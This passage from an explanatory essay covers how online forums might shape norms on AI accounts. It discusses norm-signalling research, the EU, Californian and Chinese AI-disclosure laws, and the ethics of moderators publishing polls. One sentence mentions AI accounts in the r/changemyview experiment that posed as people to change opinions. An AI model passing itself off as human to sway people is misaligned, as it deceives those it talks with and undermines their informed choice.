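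Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment before the ruling, in which they led some participants to expect a decision in favour of same-sex marriage. Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that these participants estimated higher public support than those led to expect the opposite. In the experiment, personal attitudes changed too. The survey better shows what happens outside a laboratory, where people hear many other things about the subject, but it had no comparison group of people who had not heard about the ruling.

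The ruling may have worked partly through the celebrations that followed it. In May 2022, someone leaked a draft decision that would end the constitutional right to abortion. The same research team was following about 3,000 people at the time, and found that participants' own opinions stayed the same while their estimates of public support for legal abortion rose. The estimates moved toward the protesters' position and away from the court's. Behavioral Scientist suggests that people learn more about norms from the public's reaction than from the decision.

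If moderators announce a ban on AI accounts and 50 angry members fill the thread, readers may conclude that the forum opposes the ban, even if most members privately support it. Publishing the result of a private poll in the same announcement would give readers other evidence of what members think.

A law from a distant authority can also provoke resistance. Researchers including Eric Hehman at McGill University found that anti-gay bias in the United States fell faster after states legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that had not legalised it, bias had also been falling, but it rose after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, Inverse reports. Hehman could not explain the rise from his data, but he suspected that people felt their values were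 threatened and that the effect had since faded. The states that acted for themselves were probably friendlier to same-sex marriage to begin with. Even so, a community that writes its own rule on AI participants may accept it more readily than one that receives the same rule from its platform.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules on identifying AI show how differently lawmakers have drawn the line. The table summarises the texts as lawmakers adopted them.

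| Law | Start date | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems, and some of those who use them professionally | Let people know they are dealing with an AI system, and mark generated content so that software can detect it |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Disclose that the account is a bot |
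| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who post | Attach visible labels and hidden marks, check for them, and declare AI content |

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Professional users must also disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A member who, in their spare time, posts a chatbot's answer about a broken printer does not have to label it under Article 50.

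In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that AI generators on the market before August 2026 have until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks. A platform that plans to rely on those marks on 6 December 2026 should check which date lawmakers adopted. The proposal did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

California's bot law covers only bots that pose as people to sell something or influence an election. It would probably not cover AI accounts like those in the r/changemyview experiment, which posed as people to change opinions. A separate California law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

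The Chinese measures come closest to a forum's disclosure rule, because they place duties on the people who post as well as on the services. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden marks and label the files that have them. If a file has no mark but the poster declares AI content, or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must add a more cautious label. The measures cover more cases than the EU and Californian rules, but they require platforms to inspect what everyone posts.

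None of these laws decides whether a community must admit an AI participant, and a forum may set much stricter rules. The laws may still strengthen the belief that people disapprove of hidden AI, even if nobody prosecutes a forum member. Smoking bans seem to have had a similar effect, changing what people expected of smokers in places the bans didn't cover. There seems to be no study yet of whether any of the three laws has done this. If the laws fail, the most likely reason is that honest operators label their AI accounts while those hiding theirs don't, so members keep finding hidden accounts and conclude that nobody takes the law seriously.

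### Using the levers in the invented forum

The moderators control only some of the ways to change the norm, and each can seem to work when it is failing. The table assumes that the forum wants to admit the labelled accounts.

| Lever | Who holds it | Expected effect | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Moderators, who can publish the private poll | The average guess rises from 35% towards 60%, and some of the 480 silent supporters speak up | Guesses become accurate, but nobody behaves differently |
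| Example | Respected members on both sides | More members try the accounts or openly decline them | Use rises while leaders are watching, then falls back |
| Platform design | The company that hosts the forum, and moderators within its settings | Members can recognise AI accounts and avoid them | Unlabelled AI accounts multiply, or the checks mostly catch people |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Members expect others to disapprove of hidden AI | Operators add labels only where they expect a fine |

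The moderators should start with the poll, because it takes little effort and they need the result to choose among the other methods. If the poll had shown that members already judged one another's views correctly, publishing it would have changed little, and the moderators would have had to persuade members or accept the norm as it was. They should repeat the poll after three months. If the average guess rises but open support does not, that would suggest that misjudgement was not what kept people quiet.

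If the forum wanted to keep AI accounts out, the same table would apply with the expected effects reversed. The poll would reassure objectors that they were not alone, and respected members could set an example by answering newcomers themselves.

### Whether steering a norm is manipulation

Some members will object that moderators should not try to change what people think is normal. This is a serious objection, because a norm affects people who never agreed to it, and someone can change members' conduct by changing what they believe about one another, without arguing for the change. The usual reply is that members still have a choice if moderators publish true figures and make rules that can be reversed. That is a good reply if the moderators meet several conditions.

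Accurate poll results can mislead if moderators choose which ones to publish. Suppose members are evenly divided on a question, and the moderators poll a random sample of 150 of them every three months. The highest of four results for a given side will average about 54% by chance alone. Moderators who publish only that result give members a false picture of the forum, even though they report the poll accurately. They can avoid this by announcing the question, date and sample size in advance and publishing the result whatever it is.

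Setting an example becomes manipulation when the coordination behind it is hidden. Moderators who quietly ask five respected members to praise the AI accounts in the same week are faking consensus, even though the members are real people. They can still ask for volunteers if they do so publicly and invite objectors too. Default settings need the same openness, because they work best on people who don't notice them.

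Making a rule reversible protects a community less than it seems to, because a change can be much harder to undo than to start, and a rule can change the opinions of the people who later vote on it. A trial period still helps because it forces the moderators to revisit the decision. But members who think the first six months will do lasting damage have a fair argument for refusing the trial.

If the moderators keep the poll private, they also influence the norm, because members' mistaken beliefs about one another stay in place. Publishing the result would be easier to defend, but the 400 members who object may take it as a rebuttal, when it shows only that they are outnumbered. The moderators could ask some of them to write out their best objections, then print these in full next to the 60% figure.
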